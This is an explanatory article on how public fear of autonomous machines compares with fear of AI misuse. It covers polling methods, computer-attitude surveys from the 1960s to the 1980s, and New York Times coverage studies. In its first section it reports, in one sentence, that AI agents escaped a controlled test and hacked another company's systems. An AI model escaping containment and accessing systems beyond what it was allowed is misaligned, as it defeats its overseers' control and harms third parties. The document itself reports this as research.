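# Public fear of autonomous machines and public fear of AI misuse

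## What is being compared and how it is measured

Public fear of artificial intelligence (AI) comes in two main kinds. Autonomous-machine fear is the worry that a machine will act on its own, outside human control, and harm people. Misuse fear is the worry that people, companies or governments will use a technology to harm others, for example through weapons, surveillance, fraud or spam. Both fears are about as old as the computer. Surveys, studies of press coverage and experiments cover them from the 1950s to late 2026.

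Polls vary a good deal on which fear is stronger, partly because opinion changes and partly because pollsters ask questions that measure different things. A person can hold both fears and still care more about other issues, such as the price of petrol.

### Who does the harm, and when

Fear of AI misuse concerns harm done by a person using the machine, while fear of autonomous machines concerns harm done by the machine itself. Either fear can be about the present or the future, which gives four combinations, though people often talk as though misuse were today's problem and rogue machines a problem for a later decade.

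People can already use AI to do harm. A fraudster, for example, can use a deepfake (fake audio or video generated by AI) to pose as someone's son and ask for money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes scams, fraud and blackmail with AI as well documented but notes that systematic data on how common they are remain limited. People could also use AI to do harm in the future. A dictator, for example, could use software to read every message and track every face in the country.

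Autonomous machines can also do harm now. The Straits Times article *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes one case. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company knew at first. The remaining combination is a future machine takeover, as in films. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. If an agent escapes a test and engineers then shut it down, it has acted on its own, but the incident doesn't meet that definition.

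(Existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, doesn't belong to the takeover scenario alone. Someone who used AI to design a pathogen could bring it about as well, and that would be misuse.)

A poll question that compares deepfake scams with a robot uprising varies who causes the harm, when it happens and how large it is. If most people pick the scams, they may fear human malice more than machine malice, or they may just worry more about what is already happening. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans that September to choose between two options that both described harm to humanity and gave no date. Of those polled, 52% picked humans using AI and 33% picked autonomous AI agents.

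Autonomous weapons are hard to classify as either autonomous machines or AI misuse. An army buys and launches the drone and decides which war to use it in, so people are doing the harm. But the drone selects the target, which is what bothers many critics of "killer robots". *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2024), which merges 74 existing lists of AI risks into one database, files lethal autonomous weapons under misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical weapons. That is defensible, but when a survey respondent ticks "autonomous weapons", an analyst can't tell whether they fear the people using the weapon or the machine choosing the target. Counting the answer as fear of misuse rather than fear of autonomous machines makes fear of misuse look larger.

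The word "malfunction" can mislead in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for both loss of control and ordinary unreliability, such as made-up facts and faulty code. Someone who worries that a chatbot will give bad medical advice fears a malfunction, but only worry about a machine with plans of its own counts as fear of autonomous machines.

### Harm that nobody intends

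The third kind of fear, side-effect fear, is worry about harm that nobody intends and no machine chooses, such as job loss or dependence on AI. It corresponds roughly to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls systemic risks, which include disruption of the labour market and the weakening of people's ability to think and choose for themselves. The boundary with misuse is not always clear. An employer who replaces staff with software to save money doesn't intend to hurt anyone, but the staff may see this as misuse.

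When people choose from a list of AI worries, job loss often ranks at or near the top. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, ranked it among the most prominent risks that people perceive, although most people there did not expect AI to replace them personally in the next few years. Surveys from 2026 also show a gap between personal and general worry. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of US workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. A few weeks later, *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reported that half of the adults surveyed were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. The questions aren't equivalent,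 since the economy is more than jobs and "very concerned" is a stricter test than "worry", but a good part of the fear of AI's side effects seems to be fear on behalf of other people.

One person can hold several of these fears. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch gave job losses, including his own, as his biggest worry, then brought up the robots in *The Terminator*. A poll that asked him only about AI misuse and autonomous machines would miss his main concern.

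### What each kind of question measures

A rating question asks how worried someone is about one thing at a time. It measures breadth, meaning how many people hold a given fear to a given degree. Respondents can say they are very worried about every item, so ratings tend to bunch together near the top. In an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll described in the Los Angeles Times article, about 8 in 10 US adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to give priority to protecting workers. These ratings don't show which of the two people would put first. Ratings in the form "do you agree that..." have a further weakness because less educated and less informed respondents are more inclined to agree with such statements, according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*.

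Asking people to pick their top three worries from a list fixes the bunching, because they have to choose between worries. The result ranks only the items the pollster put on the list. Suppose the list has separate entries for deepfakes, scams, surveillance and weapons, and one entry for AI acting on its own. Misuse then has four chances to make someone's top three. It might take most of the places even if more people pick "AI acting on its own" than any other single entry, and adding up the four misuse percentages would count some people two or three times. The order of the list also affects the answers. People who fill in a questionnaire themselves tend to favour items near the top, and people on the telephone tend to favour the ones they heard last, so careful pollsters shuffle the order.

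In a forced-choice question, people say which of two things worries them more. This measures only the order of their worries, so someone terrified of both and someone mildly uneasy about both can give the same answer. The results also depend on how the pollster labels the two options. In January 2002, Pew Research Center asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy against 34% for foreign policy. When the foreign option read "the war on terrorism" instead, 52% chose it and domestic policy fell to 33%. "Autonomous AI agents" is a fairly neutral label, and "robots that kill people" would probably draw a different share against the same alternative.

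An open-ended question lets people answer in their own words. As Ferrario and Stantcheva note in *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns*, this avoids suggesting options that respondents weren't thinking of or leaving out ones they were. The format can change results substantially. When Pew Research Center asked voters after the 2008 US presidential election which issue had mattered most to them, 58% chose the economy from a list of five. Without a list, 35% named the economy, and 43% gave an answer that the list didn't contain.

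Some scholars object that open-ended questions partly test how articulate people are. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, checked this on American election surveys and found that almost everyone answers, and that the few who don't seem bored by the particular question rather than unable to reply. This is reassuring, but researchers still have to decide whether an answer such as "I'm afraid of who's in control" is about machines or about billionaires.

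Polls of issue priority ask about the country's problems in general, so respondents weigh AI against issues such as inflation and immigration. These polls measure salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind or counts as a priority, rather than how bad people think it is. The best-known example is Gallup's open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country. In the July 2026 round (Gallup, 2026), less than 0.5% of respondents named the advancement of computers or technology. In the months before that, the share had reached 1% only once, in April.

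People can worry about a problem without naming it as the country's most important one, so a low share naming AI would not show that Americans were unworried about it. In April 2026, 73% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that the affordability of health care was a very big problem, but only 3% named health care when Gallup asked for the most important problem that month. The share naming a problem also follows events much more closely than ratings of its seriousness need to. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) reports that 46% named terrorism to Gallup in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and less than 1% did in August 2026. Even the share naming an economic problem, a perennial concern, changes from month to month. It went from 28% in July 2026 to 38% in August and 31% in September, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table.

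Earlier questions in a survey can shift the answers in any of these formats. In a December 2008 Pew Research Center poll, 88% of Americans who had just been asked to rate President Bush's performance said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not. Similarly, asking about runaway AI agents before asking for people's worst fear about AI can prompt them to name runaway agents.

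Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of 189 public opinion studies of AI and found that 88% of the questions dealt with what people know, believe or judge, while 4% dealt with emotions. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is a serious threat may be reporting a considered opinion without feeling afraid.

### One public, two headlines

A hypothetical example shows how much the results of two honestly conducted polls can differ. In a group of 100 people, 60 worry about both AI misuse and autonomous machines, 20 only about misuse, 10 only about machines, and 10 about neither. Of the 60 who worry about both, 40 would rank misuse first.

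| Group (invented numbers) | People | Rating: worried about misuse | Rating: worried about machines | Forced choice: misuse | Forced choice: machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about both | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Only misuse | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Only machines | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 30 |

With rating questions, the pollster gets 80 against 70, a modest lead for misuse. With a forced choice, the same people on the same day give 60 against 30. One newspaper can print "70% fear machines" and another "Misuse is the bigger worry for twice as many", and both are right. (The tempting shorter version, "Twice as many worry about misuse", is wrong. It is 80 against 70.)

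Neither the ratings nor the forced-choice result can be worked out from the other. If only 10 of the 60 people worried about both had put misuse first, the forced choice would have reversed, with 30 choosing misuse and 60 choosing machines, but the ratings would still have been 80 for misuse and 70 for machines. A public in which 60 people worry only about misuse, 30 only about machines and 10 about neither would also split 60 to 30, though nobody in it holds both fears and most people are not worried about machines.

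The real public looks more like the people in the table. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use them to harm others. Since both groups are majorities, some people must have both worries.

Headlines can also mislead by leaving out one of the answers. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British survey in which 43% thought that AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% thought it had more risks than benefits, and 14% thought the reverse. A headline that reported only the last two figures would show pessimists outnumbering optimists two to one and omit the largest group.

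### Counting themes in the press

For periods when nobody polled the public, researchers often use content analysis of newspapers, which means counting themes in a set of texts by fixed rules. The researcher chooses the texts, such as every article in one newspaper that mentions robots, defines what counts as an instance of each theme, and has people or software apply those rules to each article. Usually two people separately apply the rules to some of the same articles, to check that the results don't depend on who reads them. Done well, this shows which fears journalists presented to readers, how often, and when the mix changed.

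News coverage doesn't show what readers thought. Editors pick stories that are new or startling, and one striking press release can produce dozens of articles about a danger that few people worry about. Readers skip articles and disbelieve some of those they read. Coverage and public opinion are probably linked, and the influence may well run both ways. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) describes opinions about AI as typically the product of media and political narratives, but journalists also write about what already worries people. A rise in frightening coverage could therefore come before a rise in public fear, after it, or without one, and only polls from the same years can show which. Coverage data and polls are rarely paired this way. Of the 251 studies of attitudes to AI that the review covered, nearly 60% used surveys and 3.2% analysed news coverage.

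The same limit applies to counts of what experts write. Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries in their database by cause and attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, with the other fifth ambiguous or caused by both. The two shares are close, but they measure how often each kind of risk appears in risk lists, not how likely or severe the risks are.

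## Surveys about thinking machines and data banks, 1950s to 1980s

In February 1946 reporters went to the Moore School of Engineering in Philadelphia to see ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic calculator that engineers there had built in secret for the US Army. Arthur Burks, a mathematician, had the machine add 5,000 numbers in one second. The machine then calculated the path of an artillery shell in 20 seconds. The shell would have taken 30 seconds to reach its target.

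Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, collected 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles about the ENIAC computer from 1946 and 1947 and sorted the words in their headlines. The recurring nouns were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer, and the usual attributes were fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious. The New York Post's headline was "It Won't Mind the Baby - Yet", and the Los Alamos Times called ENIAC a mathematical Frankenstein. The photographs showed people looking small as they walked about in a huge room full of wires and lights.

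Engineers objected at once. John Mauchly, who invented ENIAC with J. Presper Eckert, told the Baltimore Sun that it did not replace original human thinking. Douglas Hartree, a British physicist who had tested the machine, wrote to the London Times to complain about its headline "An Electronic Brain". The paper printed his letter, but British press coverage did not change. Scientists also helped spread the idea of a thinking machine. The computer expert Edmund Berkeley titled his popular 1949 book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. *Imagining the thinking machine*, a study of articles in Scientific American and New Scientist from the 1950s to the early 1970s, concludes that AI researchers did as much as journalists to keep the idea alive.

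Martin argues that the headlines of 1946 shaped public opinion for decades. Her evidence is that the statements people agreed with in 1963, the year of her earliest survey, resemble those headlines. The argument is plausible, since few people had any other source of information about computers, but she has no surveys from the years between.

Many readers already knew stories about machines that defeat humans. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) mentions a 19th-century example, Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", a factory sells artificial workers, governments use them as soldiers, and the robots then revolt and exterminate humanity. The plot includes both of the fears that pollsters now set against each other, first human misuse and then machine revolt. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov called the fear that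 robots will turn on their makers the "Frankenstein complex", and gave his own robots built-in laws against harming people. Some scientists also took the danger seriously. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned in *Science* in 1960 that machines had become dangerous because they could, to a degree, think and communicate.

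Office workers had a more immediate fear, that computers would take their jobs. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, by the historian Charles Yood, describes cartoons, magazine articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s in IBM's archives. Before a company bought a computer, efficiency experts would ask its clerks to explain the dull parts of their jobs, and the clerks suspected they would be replaced. In the film *Desk Set* (1957), a new computer mistakenly fires a television network's whole research department, the head of the network, and the engineer who installed it. In a 1961 study of 20 companies, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2,800 employees whose work a large computer had affected, of whom the companies had laid off nine. Yood thinks that number makes the companies look better than they should, because some of them moved people to other departments and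 relied on women leaving when they married or became pregnant.

The computer industry responded with a public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, against the myth that electronic brains would destroy jobs. Job loss is a feared side effect of the machines, but the image of a brain also suggests a machine with ideas of its own. The cartoons don't show which of the two bothered people more.

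### Lee's survey of 1963

The first good evidence on that point came from inside the industry. In May 1963 interviewers questioned a cross-section of 3,000 Americans about computers. Robert S. Lee, a sociologist who studied public attitudes for IBM, described the findings without percentages in the trade magazine *Datamation* in December 1966. His paper *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution* appeared in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970, so writers often cite the 1963 survey as evidence of attitudes in 1970.

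Agnir (1989), in *A study of attitudes about computers among faculty of three community colleges*, reprints 17 of the statements that Lee used. Several praise computers: they speed up scientific progress, large companies need them to run efficiently, they matter to the space programme, and they will bring a better life for the average man. Martin picks out five others as the "awesome machine" view:

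- computers can think as a human being thinks;
- they make you feel that machines can be smarter than people;
- there is no limit to what they can do;
- "electronic brain machines" are strange and frightening;
- they are so amazing that they stagger the imagination.

The rest include statements that the machines help to create unemployment, that the individual will not count for much any more, and that the machines may one day be running our lives.

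Lee found two dimensions in the answers. In the mainstream view, the computer was an instrument of human purposes, a beneficial tool for business, science and space flight. In the second view, which Lee called an undercurrent of uneasiness, it was a relatively autonomous thinking entity that left people feeling awed and inferior.

Lee also found that the two attitudes were independent, so a person's score on one does not predict their score on the other. Suppose 70 people in a group of 100 admire computers as tools and 30 of the 100 find them unsettling. If the two attitudes are independent, about 21 of the 70 admirers and 9 of the other 30 will be unsettled, which is 30% of each group. If there were a single scale from friend to enemy of the computer, nearly all the unsettled people would be among the 30 who don't admire it. On this evidence, someone could be delighted by the space programme's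 computers and still feel diminished by them.

Because the two views were independent, advertising what computers could do for business and science would probably have won more people over to the first view without making anyone less uneasy, and it might even have added to the awe. Lee conceded that the industry's enthusiasm may have helped to spread the misconceptions he was describing. People thought that the computer could solve any problem and always gave the right answer. They didn't see the programmers and other people whose work made its results possible, so the machine seemed independent of anyone's will.

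Lee attributed this unease mainly to the idea that a machine could do something people had thought only humans could do, rather than to the job displacement suggested by cartoons. He compared the computer with the discoveries of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, each of which had made humanity seem less special. This differs from fear of a robot revolt, since a person can feel belittled by a machine without expecting it to harm them. Of the 17 statements, only the one about machines running our lives comes close to describing a loss of control.

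Contact with computers seemed to reduce unease. Among college-educated people without technical training, those who came across data processing at work or knew people who used computers were less likely than others to be uneasy. Lee also cited the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had studied some 60 users of an early shared computer system at MIT and found hardly any anxiety about it. Neither result proves that familiarity reduces fear, because people who dislike computers may avoid them. The idea also suited IBM, since it implied that unease was a misunderstanding that more computers would clear up. But Lee doubted that familiarity would still help once ordinary people were using programs that adapted and conversed with them.

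### Data banks and privacy

None of the 17 statements mentions privacy, spying or fraud. Over the next decade, governments and companies moved their files on individuals into data banks, collections of computer records that an organisation can search quickly and share. The danger in a data bank comes from the people who run or use it, such as a clerk who sells a file, a credit agency that holds the wrong one, or an official who reads one he shouldn't. A 1973 US government report (available online from EPIC, a privacy organisation) traced the dangers to how computers changed organisations' record-keeping.

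The Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972), a study for Canada's Department of Communications, began with discussion groups in Toronto in October 1970 about how a home computer would affect participants' lives. Women worried that it would complicate life and take over parts of their role in the family, and some people feared losing the ability to think for themselves. Few worried about privacy, and many pointed out that credit bureaux, the tax office and social security already held their details.

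The national survey that followed in June 1971 asked 1,030 Canadians to respond to statements, and more than a third saw a threat to privacy. The difference from the two earlier discussion groups may be chance, because the groups were tiny, but it also fits the general pattern that people agree with worries they wouldn't have raised themselves.

| Statement about computers (Canada, June 1971) | Agreed | Nearest kind of fear |
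|---|---|---|
| They make you feel that people are just becoming numbers | 62% | Side effect |
| They will make people think less | 55% | Side effect |
| Violation of confidentiality is likely to happen | 53% | Misuse |
| They threaten personal privacy | 37% | Misuse, mostly |
| They will take over personal lives | 28% | Unclear |
| They can think the way humans can | 14% | A belief, not a fear |

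Far more respondents agreed with the statements about misuse than with any about machines with a will of their own. The margin is hard to interpret, though, because the statements also differ in strength. Agreeing that someone will leak a file takes much less alarm than agreeing that computers will take over your life. The Canadians also took computers' abilities seriously. Although only 14% thought that computers could think like humans, 53% saw almost no limit to what computers could do, and 35% thought they could make some important decisions better than people.

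In the same year, the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), an umbrella body for computing associations, and Time magazine ran a national survey in the United States. It found that 54% agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, and 40% disagreed. Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson (1987) report in *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* that an even larger share expected computers to improve life. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972) is probably a report on the same survey. As in Lee's results, people held both good and bad opinions of computers, but the bad opinions were now about what organisations did with the machines and about becoming an entry in somebody's file, which is closer to a side effect than to misuse.

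The AFIPS/Time survey also asked about credit data banks, and 75% thought them a worthwhile use of computers. Four years later, Ahl (1976) asked a similar question in *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* and found 64% in favour. Over the same period, the share of adults who thought computers dehumanise society fell from 54% to 37%. Ahl concluded that people had become more optimistic about most uses of computers, but not about credit data banks.

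That conclusion needs a good deal of caution. The magazine Creative Computing surveyed 300 adults and 543 young people in the United States and Germany between February and July 1975, and they were not a national sample of either country. About a third of them had training or experience with computers, whereas only 13% of the Canadians surveyed in 1971 reported any direct contact with one. Such people would tend to be warmer towards computers than the general public, so the fall in the "dehumanise" figure may reflect who answered more than a change in opinion. The fall in support for data banks is harder to explain this way, because people warmer towards computers would be expected to support data banks more, but combining two countries could still have produced it.

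The young respondents differed from the adults mostly in being less sure. About as many of them thought that computers dehumanise society (40%), but only 31% disagreed, compared with 50% of adults. Among the adults, 60% thought it was possible to design computer systems that protect the privacy of data and 26% did not, compared with 49% and 16% of the young people. Someone could think this was possible and still expect companies not to do it. Nearly half the adults (48%) agreed that computer polls and predictions influence the outcome of elections, which Ahl regarded as a real danger to democracy.

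By the end of the 1970s, the pollster Louis Harris was asking Americans directly about the improper use of computers. *US weighs computers* (The Christian Science Monitor, January 1980) reported that in his national survey for an insurance company, slightly more than half of Americans saw computers as a threat to privacy, and 80% believed that computers make it easier to obtain confidential information about individuals improperly. In the same survey, 60% thought computers had improved the quality of life.

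Although 80% thought that computers made improper access to files easier, only "slightly more than half" saw computers as a threat. Some people evidently did not feel threatened by the easier access, perhaps because they trusted the people who held the files or thought that nobody would want theirs. If 60% thought that computers had improved life and 80% that they made improper access easier, at least 40% must have thought both.

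Worry about privacy seems to have been spread unusually evenly through the population. Reese and colleagues interviewed 1,076 Texans between February and May 1984 and found that 52% thought the government would be able to use new communication technology to invade people's privacy. Older people were generally gloomier about the new technology, and people with more education and income were more confident that it would be affordable and benefit everyone. But when the researchers considered age, education and income together, none of them made a significant difference to the answers on privacy. The question was only about what the government would be able to do, though, so people could agree without expecting it to invade anyone's privacy.

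### Morrison's Australian survey

In an Australian survey that P. R. Morrison published in 1983, respondents worried most about computers putting people out of work and dehumanising them. They were also uneasy about the control computers could have over their lives. Morrison compared these answers with Lee's two images of the computer, the beneficial tool and the awesome thinking machine, and suggested that attitudes might have changed over the previous decade.

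Martin dates Morrison's fieldwork to 1981, so the two surveys were 18 years apart, not ten, and they took place on different continents. The concerns were not new in 1981. In the Canadian survey, 70% had said that computers would cause unemployment or serious errors, and the statement that drew most agreement in the table above was about people turning into numbers. Martin notes that surveys in 1971, 1981 and 1991 all found a significant number of people who still saw computers as thinking machines. Fears about jobs and control most likely joined this older unease without replacing it.

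"Control over people's lives" could refer to any of the three fears: a machine that gives orders, a government or employer that uses one to give orders, or a general dependence on systems that nobody can argue with. Morrison's Australian respondents could have agreed about control while disagreeing about who would exercise it.

### How far Lee anticipated the modern contrast

Only one of Lee's two dimensions resembles part of the modern division between fear of AI misuse and fear of autonomous machines. The second dimension, about a machine that thinks for itself, is similar to fear of autonomous machines. The first was about humans using a tool, but it measured approval of that tool. People who scored low on it doubted that computers did much good, which is different from fearing that people would use them to do harm. People who scored high might have been quick to see that danger, since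 a useful tool is also useful to a thief, but they could not express this through Lee's statements.

He was comparing a hope with an unease, so the fact that the two were independent doesn't show whether fear of misuse goes together with fear of machines. Answering that question requires survey statements about both fears, which the Canadian study included.

The Canadian researchers used factor analysis, which groups statements that the same people tend to answer in similar ways. They found seven groups, which together accounted for 53% of the variation in the answers. The largest, "Depersonalization/Loss of Control", accounted for 17.4%, "Supermachine" for 4.5%, and "Invasion of Privacy/Misuse of Personal Information" for 4.3%. So by 1971 researchers could separate worry about what people would do with computer records from awe of the machine and from a general sense of losing control.

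The researchers found that men in the cities of Ontario and British Columbia were the most concerned about misuse of personal information. The people who most feared losing control were outside mainstream employment and expected computers to have a large effect on children's lives. But they also worried about leaks of personal information, so some people had both fears even though the statistics separated them.

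At an education conference in Montreal in April 1983, Walter Matthews and Abraham Wolf presented a scale for measuring attitudes to computers. The scale, which Agnir reprints, has only two factors, one appreciative and one critical. The critical factor includes statements that computers threaten privacy, that they let businesses take advantage of us, that we no longer completely control them, and that technology will destroy the human race. Someone who fears dishonest businesses can therefore get the same score as someone who fears human extinction.

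The two results are less contradictory than they look. The number of factors depends partly on how many the researcher decides to keep, and with only two, most complaints fall under the same one. People who criticize computers in one way tend to criticize them in others, so a two-factor scale captures a real pattern. A seven-factor analysis picks up the smaller differences among these critics. Neither shows which fear was stronger, because nobody had asked people to choose.

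Another difficulty with all these surveys is that their statements make the computer the subject of the sentence, saying that computers threaten privacy or that computers reduce us to numbers. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who interviewed people about their relationships with computers, thought this way of talking did some harm. Her 1980 essay *Computer as Rorschach* argues that organisations violated people's privacy long before they had computers, and that complaints about "computers and privacy" take attention away from those organisations. In one of her examples, an airline can't honour some reservations and a clerk tells the angry passengers that the computer fouled up, so nobody has to ask about the airline's booking policy.

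Turkle thought that in such cases people treated the computer as an autonomous entity that could act and so could be blamed, even when they knew well how computers worked. If she was right, some of the people who told pollsters that computers threatened their privacy were afraid of a company or a government, and some of those who said that computers were taking control of their lives may have been too.

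## Newspaper coverage and the first polls on machines threatening humanity, 1986 to 2017

In 1987 the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans what effect computers with artificial intelligence would have on society if scientists managed to develop them. According to Monmouth University, whose pollsters repeated the question in 2015, 39% expected more harm than good, 20% expected more good than harm, and 29% expected equal amounts. The question mentioned AI by name, unlike the statements in Lee's survey, but it did not specify the kind of harm. Respondents might have been thinking of lost jobs, missiles under computer control, or HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

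Few pollsters asked about AI again before the mid-2010s, so the main evidence for the years between is what newspapers printed.

### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected every article *The New York Times* published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than 3 million in all. They split the articles into paragraphs and kept the little over 8,000 that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They chose paragraphs because annotators reading a whole article would often miss the relevant passage, while a single sentence might refer to AI only as "it".

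Three people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for pay, then read each paragraph for 15 cents a time. They rated on five-point scales how closely it related to AI and how pessimistic or optimistic it was about AI's future. They also ticked which hopes or concerns from a fixed list it expressed, such as better healthcare or the loss of human control. The annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph was about AI and 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic.

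The annotators agreed much less about particular concerns, so Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many of them had to tick a concern before a paragraph counted as expressing it. They tested this on military uses of AI by reading every paragraph that at least one annotator had ticked. All three annotators had ticked only 18% of the paragraphs that did express the concern. Requiring two ticks gave no false alarms but missed 41% of the genuine cases. Requiring one tick missed none, because they checked only paragraphs with at least one tick, but about a fifth of the paragraphs it counted were false alarms. They settled on one tick because many of the concerns were rare.

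From these labels they calculated the yearly figures:

- **Amount of coverage:** the number of articles with a paragraph rated above 3 for relevance to AI, divided by the number of all articles in the newspaper that year.
- **Tone:** the number of AI articles with an average rating above 3 (optimistic) and the number below 3 (pessimistic).
- **Each hope or concern:** the number of AI articles with at least one paragraph expressing it, divided by the number of all AI articles that year.

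If the newspaper ran 100 articles about AI in a year and six of them had a paragraph about losing control, the figure for loss of control would be 6%, even if the rest of each article was about something else.

Coverage of AI fell after 1987, at the start of the AI winter, a slump in the field, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose sharply from late 2009. The share of articles discussing AI was more than four times as high in 2016 as in 2009, according to a summary on the technology website HackerNoon. Fast and Horvitz aren't sure why, but they note that neural networks had begun to do well at language and perception, and that the newspaper had run a front-page story about a meeting of AI scientists at Asilomar, California. Throughout the 30 years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

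Worry about losing control of AI grew all the same.

| Concern | What the annotators looked for | Nearest kind of fear | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People lose control of powerful AI, as in films | Autonomous machines | Share of AI articles more than tripled since the 1980s |
| Lack of ethics | AI has no moral reasoning and so does harm | Autonomous machines, mostly | More common |
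| Military use | AI kills people or makes war more likely | Misuse or autonomous machines | Growing |
| Effect on work | AI takes people's jobs | Side effect | Sharp rise in recent years |

Fast and Horvitz give a number only for loss of control and describe the other changes in words, so their account doesn't show which worry was most common. The increases in worry about loss of control and about AI's lack of ethics also partly overlap. One of their examples of worry about ethics is an article explaining why Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking feared AI.

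The tripling started from a low share. There were only 231 mentions of loss of control in 30 years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a few articles more or less in the 1980s would have changed the share a good deal.

A larger problem for comparing the two fears is that the annotators' list had no item for surveillance, fraud or crime. Fast and Horvitz give surveillance as an example of a pessimistic theme, but an article about it could count only as pessimistic in general. Military use is the only item on the list that covers much misuse. The search terms probably widened the gap, because journalists tend to write "AI" or "robot" when a machine seems to act by itself and "software" when somebody uses it on somebody else. A 2013 article about the US government's collection of phone records would be in the sample only if it mentioned AI. The study is good evidence that *The New York Times*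 wrote more about losing control, but it doesn't show that this fear overtook fear of misuse.

To see whether the trend went beyond one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz used their labelled paragraphs to train software to recognise the loss-of-control theme, then ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 on the discussion site Reddit that mentioned "artificial intelligence". When they checked 100 posts by hand, about 80% of those the software had flagged did contain the theme. The share of posts about losing control changed over time much as it did in the newspaper. But Reddit users often discuss news articles, and the software was trained on the newspaper's paragraphs, so the two sources are less independent than they seem.

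Only short abstracts were available for earlier years. Between 1956 and 1986, 40 abstracts mentioned AI and 247 mentioned robots. These robots were mostly missiles in the 1950s and spacecraft in the 1960s and 1970s. The first article about AI taking jobs and the first report of a robot killing a factory worker appeared in the early 1980s.

### The Asilomar meeting of 2009

To illustrate the fear of losing control, Fast and Horvitz quote the opening of that front-page story, The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), in which computer scientists debate whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. The story's photograph shows a robot that can plug itself in to recharge, captioned with the question of whether today's servant will be tomorrow's master.

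The scientists were less worried than the headline suggests. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had set up the panel in 2008, partly in response to what AAAI called anxieties about AI among scientists and the public. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report that the members, who met in February 2009, were sceptical of large-scale loss of control and of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The members wanted to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. They also thought that the public, like science-fiction writers, dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked nearer problems, though the report cites no survey of public opinion.

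The panel took misuse more seriously. One of its three groups considered how people, organisations and hostile governments might use AI maliciously. The group knew of no such case yet, but it imagined a computer virus that would study a person or company for a long time and then secretly do something harmful. It recommended starting research on defences before criminals tried this.

According to the newspaper, the scientists paid particular attention to how criminals might use AI, such as a speech system that passes for a human being or software that mines the personal information on smartphones. Fraudsters now use AI-generated voices. The scientists also agreed that robots able to kill autonomously either existed already or soon would. Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, arrived very optimistic about AI and left wanting to speak out about how much data organisations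 were collecting on people's private lives.

The article's headline was about loss of control, but a passage in the middle was about criminals misusing AI. Fast and Horvitz counted the article as an example of worry about losing control, and their list has no item that fits the passage about criminals. If many articles were like this one, the newspaper study overstates how much journalists and their sources were thinking about machine takeover.

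### What put machine takeover in the news

In May 2014, when the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked in The Independent whether people were taking AI seriously enough. In their article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, they wrote that AI's short-term effects would depend on who controlled it, and its long-term effects on whether anyone could control it. This resembles the contrast between misuse and autonomous machines, but they treated the two as successive stages of one problem. Their near-term example was a weapon that chooses its own targets.

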